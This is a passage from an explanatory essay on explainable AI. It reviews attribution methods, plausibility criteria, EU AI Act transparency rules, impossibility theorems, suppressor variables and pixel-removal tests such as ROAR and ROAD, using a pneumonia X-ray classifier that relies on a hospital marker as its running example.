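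Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs* (short for "separating idealisations from deceptive explanations"), replies that a method can share the aims of a good idealisation without being one. In 2021, for example, the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled nitrogen pollution and, to save computing time, assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres. Nitrogen from farms could travel much further in the model. The assumption simplified the model but also shifted blame from motorways to farms, and RIVM later removed it.

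Sullivan applies a theory of idealisation on which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result. One test of whether an explanation meets this standard is to remove every feature it treats as irrelevant and see whether the network's decision stays the same. If LIME highlights only the lung, and covering the marker changes the label to "healthy", LIME has distorted something that made a difference. Another test is whether the explanation model reproduces the network's outputs. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method reached only about 85% agreement, and LIME often scored lower.

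This is the most serious objection to Fleisher because it applies the same standard that justifies using the gas law. Physicists can add terms for molecular interactions, calculate that these hardly matter at low pressure, and switch to another law when they do matter. Someone looking at a LIME picture usually has no similar calculation to rely on. Sullivan adds that physicists know where the gas law is inaccurate, while most people given an explanation of a network don't know where that explanation is inaccurate.

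Fleisher anticipates part of this and concedes that well-supported uses of these methods may be rare now. The two positions are therefore closer than they look. Fleisher shows that an approximate explanation can give real understanding, but as Sullivan shows, each method must pass tests before we can say that its explanations do so.

### Understanding for a particular audience

Fleisher defines a model as explainable to a particular person if it comes with an explanation that puts that person in a position to understand why the model made its decision. In 2019, the philosopher Andrés Páez had taken a similar approach that, as Fleisher notes, also starts from understanding and treats explanation as a form of communication.

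An audience can be satisfied with a false account. Fleisher addresses this danger by arguing that understanding is more than a feeling. A person must accept the explanation and be able to use its information about causes. For example, a radiologist who understands that the marker raised the score should be able to say how the score would change without the marker.

That answer helps, but correct predictions alone don't show that someone understands a model. Someone who believed that COMPAS used race might predict many of its scores correctly and still be wrong about how it works. There is also little agreement on what the audience has to achieve. Speith and colleagues argue that the field is held back because it is unclear what understanding an AI system means. Lawyers who demand understanding and computer scientists who promise it may mean different things by it.

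### Agreement with human reasoning

Researchers often avoid these difficulties by grading an explanation on its plausibility, for example by measuring how much a heatmap overlaps a region that a person has marked. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a review of 312 papers that introduced explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, the most common criterion.

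The paper argues that this applies a standard from a different task. It makes sense to judge a network's X-ray labels against a radiologist's, but an explanation of the network should match what the network did, and the network may not have reasoned like a radiologist. The paper compares explanation methods to telescopes, which should show what is there whether or not the astronomer expected it.

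Choosing explanation methods for their plausibility can also do harm. If developers choose the method with the most convincing heatmaps without changing the network, the network makes just as many mistakes, but more of them look reasonable. The paper calls a plausible explanation of a wrong decision "misleading".

According to one of its theorems, a person working with a model cannot form a team more accurate than its better member if the person accepts answers based on how plausible the explanations are, and plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right. Suppose the network is right 90% of the time and a physician is right 80% of the time, whether or not the network is right. If the physician accepts 70% of the network's labels regardless of their correctness, the team's accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%, below the network's own 90%. If the physician accepts 95% of the correct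 labels and only 40% of the wrong ones, the team's accuracy rises to about 94%.

The theorem assumes that acceptance depends only on plausibility, and a physician who also reads the X-ray independently might do better. But its main condition seems realistic, because the researchers had found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions in two medical imaging tasks.

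An explanation can also be understood without being plausible. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier that distinguishes bees from flies relies on a flower in the picture. A heatmap on the flower may puzzle the user, but a caption naming the flower makes clear what the classifier did, even though a flower is a poor basis for telling the insects apart. The words "hospital marker" could do the same for the X-ray.

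The paper would keep plausibility as an intermediate measure rather than a goal. Researchers would calculate how strongly it correlates with something the user needs to know, such as whether the prediction is correct. For 16 methods on a brain tumour grading task, the correlations were only about 0.3 to 0.4.

This is an improvement, but it can penalise faithful methods, as the hospital marker shows. A network that relies on the marker will often be right at the hospitals that supplied the training images. A faithful method would highlight the marker on many of these correctly labelled X-rays, and would score poorly because correct predictions would come with implausible explanations. The paper's analysis assumes that the methods are already reasonably faithful. The correlation could reward the wrong method unless faithfulness is checked separately. With that check, it is a useful measure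 of whether explanations help people to catch errors, which is a different question from whether the explanations are faithful.

### Four readers of one X-ray

The example X-ray shows how much the needs of different readers vary.

| Reader | Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the network rely on the marker, and how often? | The marker's effect on the score across many X-rays, and its frequency in the training data |
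| Radiologist | Should I believe this label? | Whether the lung or the marker produced this score, and how often the network is wrong on similar images |
| Patient | What part did the network play in my diagnosis, and has anyone checked it? | The reasons for the diagnosis and the role of the score, in ordinary words |
| Regulator | Does the system work as claimed wherever hospitals will use it? | Error rates by hospital and patient group, and evidence that any explanations it provides are faithful |

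A developer can work with technical detail and has time to run further tests, but a radiologist has a patient waiting and needs to understand the decision about this image, perhaps including why the network classified it as pneumonia rather than another lung disease. The radiologist can use a statement such as "the marker contributed 0.6 to the score" only if someone has explained what the marker is and that it carries no medical information.

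Someone refused a bank loan may want to know what to do differently, such as paying off a debt, and counterfactual explanations can provide this. A patient cannot do anything about the marker and would benefit more from a second reading of the X-ray. Fleisher points out that people affected by a decision are also owed its justification, which must be true as well as understandable. If the hospital tells the patient "The computer saw signs of infection in your lung" when the score came from the marker, the reason it gives is easy to understand but false.

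A regulator may need few explanations of single images, since tests at other hospitals can reveal a loss of accuracy without them. But if the manufacturer advertises heatmaps as a safety feature, the regulator has to find out whether they are faithful, and convincing examples would not be enough to show that.

### Whom the law addresses

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, different people also receive different information. In the Act's terms, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is an organisation that uses it professionally, such as the hospital in the X-ray example.

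Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't require a heatmap for every decision. A warning that accuracy falls at hospitals outside the training data might serve a radiologist better than a heatmap. Article 11 also requires providers to prepare technical documentation that lets authorities check whether the system complies.

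Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital would have to explain its own decision and the system's part in it, which is much less than explaining the network's internal workings.

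The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, except those for critical infrastructure. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, not because it is listed in Annex III. A patient with the example X-ray would therefore usually have no claim under Article 86, but might have one if the hospital used the score to decide whom to treat first in an emergency.

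Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 and the requirements on Annex III systems apply from 2 August 2026, and the requirements on high-risk products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, to as late as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. On either timetable, Article 13 does not yet bind the maker of a diagnostic X-ray system in December 2026.

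The EU's data protection law contains an older right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions with significant effects. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case about an Austrian phone company that had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. By that standard, a complete record of a network's arithmetic would not satisfy the law. The right would probably apply to the X-ray only if the hospital acted on the score with little or no review by a physician.

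## Mathematical results on importance scores

A physician or a regulator can act on the numbers in a heatmap only if it is clear what they measure. Some researchers have tried to settle this mathematically, either by stating conditions that a good score should meet and proving which methods meet them, or by proving which conclusions a certain kind of score can support. A proof covers every network that satisfies its assumptions, which no collection of examples can do, so the assumptions deserve most of the attention.

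### Axioms for attribution

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms after failing to find a reliable experimental test. They define an attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature. The number a_i is the contribution of feature i to the output F(x), compared with the output F(x′) for a baseline x′. This leaves the word "contribution" open, and the axioms narrow it down:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the change in the output, so a_1 + ... + a_n = F(x) − F(x′).
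- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, F = pF1 + qF2, then its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs, a_i(F) = p·a_i(F1) + q·a_i(F2).
- Sensitivity, part (a): if x and x′ differ only in feature i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then a_i ≠ 0.
- Sensitivity, part (b): if F does not depend on feature i at all, then a_i = 0.

Plain gradients fail part (a). Suppose a network has a single input x and output F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. Completeness rules out this failure, because when only one feature has changed, that feature's score must equal the whole change in the output.

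Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same scores. LRP and DeepLIFT, two methods that pass the output back through the network layer by layer, violate this requirement. That would not necessarily be a fault by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, which depends on a network's internal steps.

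Friedman's theorem on cost sharing implies that only path methods, and averages of them, always satisfy completeness, linearity, part (b) of sensitivity and implementation invariance. A path method moves from the baseline to the input along some route and adds up the gradients on the way. Integrated gradients takes the straight route, which is the only single route that always treats interchangeable features alike. The Shapley value, which SHAP approximates, is an average over several routes, so it also satisfies the axioms.

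Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide the same score differently. Suppose a network's score is the smaller of two numbers, the strength of the cloudy patch (1) and the strength of the marker (3), so the score is 1. Both strengths are 0 in the baseline. Along the straight path from the baseline to the image, the patch is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley value is calculated by adding the features one at a time and averaging over both orders. The score stays at 0 until the second feature is added, so each feature gets 1/2. The example is adapted from Sundararajan and colleagues, who did not use an X-ray, and they call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

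Both results are calculated correctly. Integrated gradients credits the feature that limited the score along the path from the baseline, while the Shapley value reflects that the score needs both features. A developer who took the marker's zero to mean that the network ignores the marker would be wrong, because removing the marker would cut the score from 1 to 0. The axioms permit that zero because part (a) of sensitivity covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in a single feature.

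### Features that only remove noise

Axioms about the network also don't establish whether a highlighted feature has anything to do with pneumonia. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the popular uses of attribution all assume such a connection. They regard the axioms as useful sanity checks that don't define correctness, and they give a small example in which this assumption is false.

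The example has two features, X1 and X2, and a label Z that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The features are X = aZ + H with a = (1, 0), so the label affects only X1. H is random noise in both features, with variances s1² and s2² and correlation c. On an X-ray, for example, X1 could be the brightness of the lung and X2 the brightness of an empty strip beside the patient. Pneumonia brightens the lung, and a change in exposure brightens or darkens both regions.

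The best linear classifier weights the features in proportion to (1, −c·s1/s2). With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, c·s1/s2 is about 1.01. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are about 0.70 for the lung and −0.71 for the strip. The strip's weight is slightly larger in absolute value than the lung's, even though the strip contains no information about the label.

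The classifier subtracts the strip's brightness because this cancels most of the noise in the lung's brightness. The variance of the noise falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288, and accuracy rises from about 87% with the lung alone to 97% with both features. The strip alone would give 50%, the same as guessing. Because the strip helps only in combination with the lung, it is a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues expect suppressors to be common in real data. For instance, blood pressure may indicate a disease and also vary with age, so a model may use age to correct the blood pressure even if the disease is equally common at all ages. In photographs, lighting and weather could be suppressors.

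Under their criterion, the statistical association property, a method may score a feature x_j as important only when x_j and the label y are statistically dependent. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for what popular methods return in the example. Every method in the following table lacks the property. The table's results use the numbers above and a baseline of zero.

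| Method | How it scores a feature | Result for the strip |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition | By its weight, if the model is linear | −0.71 |
| LIME | Fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies | Roughly proportional to −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the weight by the difference from the baseline | −0.71 times the strip's brightness |
| Interventional SHAP | Fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones | −0.71 times the strip's brightness |
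| Observational SHAP | Fills in hidden features with values that fit the visible ones | Usually not zero, and dependent on the lung too |
| Partial dependence plot | Plots the average output against the feature | A line with a slope of −0.71 |
| Counterfactual | Finds the nearest input on the border between the labels | Changes the strip about as much as the lung |
| Pixel flipping | Removes the feature and measures the loss | Accuracy falls from 97% to 87% |
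| Permutation importance | Shuffles the feature's values among images | Accuracy falls from 97% to 81% |

Pixel flipping is also a common test of whether other methods are faithful, so a method that highlights the strip would pass.

A few methods do give the strip a score of zero. One, called Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. That covariance is zero for the strip because the classifier has removed the shared noise from its output. Wilming and colleagues found that the strip also gets zero from two methods based on the average output at each value of a feature, and from one version of the Shapley value that divides up the variance the model explains. All of these methods use the statistics of the training data as well as the model.

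The problem arises even in a simple model. This classifier consists of two weights, which makes it as easy to read as the models Rudin recommends, but a reader can still misunderstand it.

### True of the model, misleading about the data

One reply is that the classifier does use the strip, since editing the strip's pixels and leaving the lung alone changes the output. The score of −0.71 is then true of the model, and it misleads only a reader who takes it as a statement about pneumonia. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, also distinguish features that influence a model's decision from features that are statistically related to its target. They object that people infer the second from the first. For example, if a model uses a patient's sex to correct the baseline of a disease marker, a clinician may conclude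 that the disease is more common in one sex.

Haufe and colleagues also doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning. In their second example, X1 = Y − X2, and the best model adds the two features, so its output is exactly Y. If the exposure changes when someone takes the X-ray, X1 and X2 change together and the output stays the same. If someone edits X2 in the stored file, the output changes. So whether the model uses X2 depends on which change the user has in mind.

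In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think that interventional and observational SHAP both have their uses. They compared the two on a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they set the features to their average values one by one, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the interventional scores. For a linear model, interventional SHAP gives feature i the score β_i(x_i − μ_i), its weight times its distance from the average. Observational SHAP spreads credit over correlated features, including some that the model never receives as input, and changing those doesn't affect the output.

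Chen and colleagues also ran a second test, simulating a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Observational SHAP found more of the 40, because the model had picked out single genes from groups that vary together. They conclude that the choice of method depends on the application, and that most uses of explainable AI call for scores that are true to the model. That seems right for a developer who wants to know what the pneumonia network responds to.

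Observational SHAP still credits suppressors, so it is not a safe guide to the data either. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show why with a blood test. Glucose G depends on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1 or 0) and on the carbohydrates C in a breakfast that the patient should have skipped: G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y, plus noise. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes in a patient who ate nothing, but it is the expected reading for a patient with C = 100 and no diabetes. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrates are therefore less likely to have diabetes, and the Shapley values make carbohydrates look protective. Martin and Haufe correct this by supplying a causal diagram and calculating with glucose set to a value instead of observed at it, and the carbohydrates' score becomes zero. They argue that data alone cannot in general provide this correction, and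 most image collections have no such diagram.

Martin and Haufe also concede that looking at features one at a time isn't enough. Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two marks appears on an image, and each mark appears independently on half of the images. Neither mark alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. A correct explanation would have to mention both marks, but the statistical association property would exclude them. The property is therefore too strict to require of every explanation. It is also too weak to expose the hospital marker, because that marker is associated with pneumonia in the training data. The property is useful as a warning against misreading highlights. For example, a developer who mistook the strip for a shortcut and removed it would reduce accuracy by ten percentage points.

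### What complete and linear scores can reveal about a network

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine whether importance scores can be used to answer questions about the network itself, rather than the data. They consider a user who wants to know how the output behaves near an image x when feature j moves by up to a distance δ and the other features stay the same. The user sees only the scores and must decide between two possibilities, for example that the output rises or falls with the feature.

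Let p be the probability that the user decides correctly when the output rises, and q the probability when it falls, each for the network where that probability is lowest. Tossing a coin gives p + q = 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that p + q is at most 1 for any complete and linear method, such as SHAP or integrated gradients, however the user interprets the scores.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range in question, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the possible networks include functions that behave in either of the two ways near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The result would fail without the second assumption, because most attribution methods give the right answer for a purely linear model.

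A case with one feature shows how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. By completeness, the score must equal F(1) − F(0). One network's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 at the input and keeps rising beyond it. Another network's output rises from 0 to 0.7 when the feature is 0.8, then falls, passing through 0.5 at the input. The feature scores 0.5 in both networks, but a small increase in it raises the first output and lowers the second. With many features, the proof uses networks that depend on feature j alone. Linearity reduces the problem to that feature, and completeness sets its score to the output at the input x minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the function far from x can give that average any value while leaving the function near x unchanged.

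Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to two practical tasks. The first is recourse, where someone wants to know whether to increase or decrease a feature to get a better result, such as a loan. The second is detecting spurious features, which means checking whether certain pixels, such as a watermark on an X-ray, affect the output at all. In both tasks, relying on the scores alone is not guaranteed to work better than guessing.

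A guarantee has to hold even for the least favourable network, so the methods may do better on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried both tasks. On the three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs), SHAP, integrated gradients, gradients and LIME all did about as well as guessing, although the theorem does not cover the last two. The tests used single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own, so they don't show how the methods would do on a whole region such as a marker. On tables of data with few features, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing.

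Although gradients fail the sensitivity axiom, they can show whether the output reacts to a feature if the change δ in that feature is small enough. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the network repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose a user wants to detect whether a 5% change in a pixel can move the output by 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the pixel does. By their formula, testing five random values of the pixel would detect such an effect with 92% probability and never give a false alarm. For ten pixels that vary independently, about 20,000 runs would be needed.

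A hospital marker covers more than ten pixels, so nobody could try all its variations. But some narrower questions take only two runs of the network, such as how this X-ray's score changes when another hospital's marker replaces the present one. DeGrave and colleagues tested this kind of question when they swapped markers.

### Rankings when several models fit equally well

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features can substitute for each other, no ranking can guarantee that the most important feature will still be the most important after developers retrain the network.

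If every X-ray from one hospital has both a corner marker and a line of text along the edge, the two cues are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, and a network could be equally accurate with either. Chance factors in training, such as the random starting weights, decide which one it relies on more. This situation has the Rashomon property, named after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same event. Let φ_j(f) be the overall importance of feature j in model f. The property holds if for any two collinear features j and k there are models f and f′ with φ_j(f) > φ_k(f) and φ_k(f′) > φ_j(f′).

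Caraker and colleagues consider three properties that one might want in a ranking:

- It is faithful if it puts j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for all the models.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other. This has nothing to do with scores adding up.

Suppose a ranking were complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it puts one of the cues first, say the marker. Because it is stable, it puts the marker first for every network, including one that relies more on the text. But a faithful ranking for that network puts the text first, so no ranking can have all three properties.

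The result depends on whether the Rashomon property holds. Caraker and colleagues show that the property follows from symmetry. If exchanging the two cues leaves the statistics of the data unchanged, and the exchanged version of every network is also a possible network, then for every network that favours the marker there is an equally accurate one that favours the text. Real cues are seldom perfectly symmetrical, but Caraker and colleagues still found frequent reversals between retrained models, mainly in decision trees trained on tables of data. Reversals could easily occur in image models too, since Zech and colleagues found that many regions of an X-ray can reveal the hospital.

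Caraker and colleagues verified their work in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The files contain 305 theorems and 16 axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The proof of the central impossibility result uses none of these axioms, but it assumes the Rashomon property. The conclusion therefore certainly follows from that property, but Lean cannot establish that a given set of pneumonia networks has it.

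The further results depend on the axioms. One is a formula for how much a type of decision-tree model exaggerates the importance of one correlated feature over another, and it relies on assumed counts of how often the trees use each feature. The impossibility result for neural networks assumes that training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant. Checking the proofs in Lean also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms, which Caraker and colleagues then repaired. Lean does not check the surrounding text, which wrongly says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, even though SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

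Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of about 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie where the average does not separate two features. The result describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it may be wrong about the one network a hospital has installed, which could rely almost entirely on the marker.

The theorem does not prevent that installed network's ranking from being faithful and reproducible, because the network's weights are fixed, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge. If two networks rely on different cues, correct explanations of them ought to differ. The theorem is a problem for anyone who generalises from one network's ranking, such as a researcher who publishes a list of the most important signs of pneumonia.

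### Choosing the task

Some of the proposed criteria contradict each other. In the example of the lung and the strip, two X-rays that differ only in the strip get different outputs, so part (a) of the sensitivity axiom requires a nonzero score for the strip. The statistical association property requires that the strip not count as important. No method can satisfy both, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. Pattern's score of zero for the strip would mislead a user who wants to know whether editing the strip changes the output, and the gradient's score of −0.71 would mislead one who wants to know where the disease is visible.

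Haufe and colleagues therefore want developers to begin by finding out what the people who will use the explanations need to know, and to turn that into a formal problem before designing a method. Proofs and tests on data with known answers would follow. They accept that this will produce several notions of correctness for different uses, and that no proof can show that a formal problem captures what the users meant.

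In Bilodeau and colleagues' version of the watermark question, a network is insensitive to a feature if small changes in that feature leave the output the same. The network F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) meets this definition at x = 2 because its output is flat there, but setting x to 0 would cut the output from 1 to 0. If x were the visibility of the hospital marker, repeated queries near x = 2 would correctly show that making the marker slightly fainter has no effect, but the developer would still not know that the pneumonia score depends on the marker being there.

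## Tests that alter the image or the network

A developer can test whether the pneumonia score depends on the marker by removing the marker and running the network again. Many tests of explanations do this systematically. They assume that if an explanation is correct, changing the parts it highlights as important will change the output a lot, and changing the rest will change it little. These tests don't require anyone to decide in advance where the network should look. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) chose this approach in *RISE* because a network might recognise a car partly by the road. Comparing its heatmap with a box drawn around the car would then count the correctly highlighted road as an error.

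### Removing pixels in order of importance

The oldest of these tests is pixel flipping, which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015. The tester ranks the pixels by their heatmap scores, replaces the highest-ranked one with an uninformative value, records the network's output, and continues down the ranking. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the usual summary score:

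AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum of f(x_0) − f(x_k) for k = 1 to L

Here f(x_0) is the probability of the label for the intact image, and f(x_k) is the probability after k replacements. The tester averages the result over many images. If the probability of pneumonia falls from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 in three steps, the drops are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and the score is 1.6/4 = 0.4. A higher score is better. The tester can also start with the least important pixels, in which case the probability should fall slowly and a lower score is better.

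Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two curves that work similarly. The deletion curve plots the label's probability against the share of pixels removed, starting with the most important, and a small area under the curve counts as good. The insertion curve plots the probability as pixels are added to an image without detail, again starting with the most important, so a large area counts as good.

The deletion and insertion curves use different fillings. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues replace the removed pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas the first pixels to appear might form an oval, and the network might classify the image as a balloon.

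The deletion and insertion curves also favour different heatmaps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it at first, while insertion starts far from it. A diffuse heatmap adds more secondary detail early and does better at insertion, while a sharply focused one does better at deletion.

### Images unlike any in the training set

The main objection to these tests is that an X-ray full of grey holes is unlike any image in the training set. If the score falls, the cause may be the loss of important pixels or the unfamiliar holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect of such holes on a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy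 fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the useful information.

Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the most important 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each setting.
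4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means a better heatmap.

On all three photo collections, the basic methods (gradients, integrated gradients and a gradient variant called guided backpropagation) did worse than a random choice of pixels. They did no better than a filter that finds edges and ignores the network. Two methods did much better than random. Both compute heatmaps for 15 noisy copies of the image, then one takes the variance of the heatmaps and the other takes the average of their squares.

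Retraining makes the grey holes familiar, but the accuracy in step 4 then belongs to new networks, which may use different cues from the original. Suppose a pneumonia network relies entirely on the marker, and its heatmap correctly highlights the marker. After the developer removes the markers, the new networks can learn to use the cloudy patches instead. Their accuracy hardly falls, so the correct heatmap gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when cues are redundant, accuracy can stay high until all of them are gone. They suggest watching for a sudden drop as the tester removes more pixels.

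Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has a related problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the uninformative features. With retraining, it fell only after they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gave a bad ranking a good score. But the formula for the data adds the same source of noise to all 16 features, so the 12 uninformative ones are suppressor variables, which the original model uses to cancel that noise. Removing them lowered accuracy because the model depended on them. Retraining showed that the ranking was wrong about which features carried information about the label, but ROAR could not show which features the original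 model used.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies another flaw: the shape of the removed area can reveal the label. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, the tester greys it out, and the new network learns to predict the label from the position of the grey area. Accuracy stays high, so the good heatmap fails the test. To measure this effect, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the outlines of the areas removed from small photographs in ten classes. With one type of heatmap, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

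Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. With ROAD, tests with and without retraining ranked the methods in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.94, where 1 means the same order), so ROAD skips the retraining and needs about 1% of the computing time. Agreement between the rankings from removing the most important pixels first and from removing the least important first also rose, from about 0 to about 0.6.

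ROAD doesn't fully remove the influence of the hole's shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred heatmaps before testing them. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so for a given image it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. This is probably because the tests then remove solid blocks of pixels, which takes more information out of a photograph than removing scattered pixels does. Song and colleagues also removed pixels from bird photographs without using any information about the network. Retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when the removed pixels formed one random rectangle of the same area.

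This casts some doubt on the two methods that did best in the original ROAR study. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. The two methods' advantage may therefore come partly from the shape of their heatmaps. Random blocks would have been a fairer comparison than random pixels.

Song and colleagues also prove that a heatmap can score better on ROAR after losing all its information about the network. In a version of their example, each image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. One network relies on the first pixel. Another relies on the second and so can only guess. A correct heatmap of the second network marks the second pixel, but new networks trained without that pixel still reach 100% accuracy. A heatmap that marks the first pixel regardless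 of the network brings accuracy down to 50% each time, which is the best possible score. ROAR rewards finding what is informative in the data. This differs from what the network uses whenever the network has learned the wrong thing, which is when a developer most needs the explanation.

Realistic infilling tests the original network, so it is the better choice for explaining a particular model. But the tester must decide what to put in place of the removed pixels. An average of the neighbouring pixels is reasonable for a few scattered pixels, but much less reasonable for a whole lung. A more sophisticated infilling program trained on X-rays with markers might put a marker back in the corner.

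### When either cue is enough

Even a perfect infill would leave one difficulty. Suppose the network gives a score of 1 for "pneumonia" if the X-ray contains the cloudy patch or the marker, and 0 if it contains neither. The example X-ray contains both, so removing only one would leave the score at 1. This is called overdetermination, because each cue is enough to produce the same output.

| What the tester measures | Patch | Marker |
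|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score after removing only this cue | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in the score after adding this cue to an X-ray with neither | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, the average over both orders of adding the cues | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All of these numbers are correct. The first row shows that removing either cue alone would not have changed the network's label. The second shows that each cue alone could have produced the label. The Shapley value divides the credit between the cues so that their shares add up to the score. A radiologist would be wrong to conclude from the zeros that the network ignores the lung and the marker, or from the ones that it needs the marker.

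The patch and the marker are each sufficient for the label, and neither is necessary. Deletion mainly tests necessity and insertion mainly tests sufficiency, so they can disagree about the same heatmap. With the shoulder as an irrelevant third region, each region counts as a third of the image. One heatmap ranks the patch first, then the marker, then the shoulder, and another ranks the patch first, then the shoulder, then the marker. Both have an insertion area of 0.83, because the patch alone raises the score to 1. Their deletion areas are 0.5 and 0.83, where lower is better, so the second heatmap scores worse for ranking the marker below the shoulder.

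Deletion areas also depend on the network. If the network needed both cues instead of either one, the first heatmap would be just as correct, but its deletion area would be 0.17 instead of 0.5. A developer who compares two networks by deletion area may conclude that one has better explanations when it only has fewer backup cues.

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, designed a metric for such cases. They object that deletion assumes a single correct explanation, and show an image that a network classifies correctly both from the highlighted region alone and from everything except that region. Their metric, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), has two parts:

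Base score = ½ × [(inside − outside) + (show − hide)]

MSI = base score − highlighted share of the image

"Inside" is the network's accuracy on the highlighted region alone, and "outside" is its accuracy on the rest of the image alone. "Show" is the average accuracy as the tester reveals the highlighted region, strongest pixels first. "Hide" is the average accuracy as the tester removes that region in the same order, after the rest of the image has been removed.

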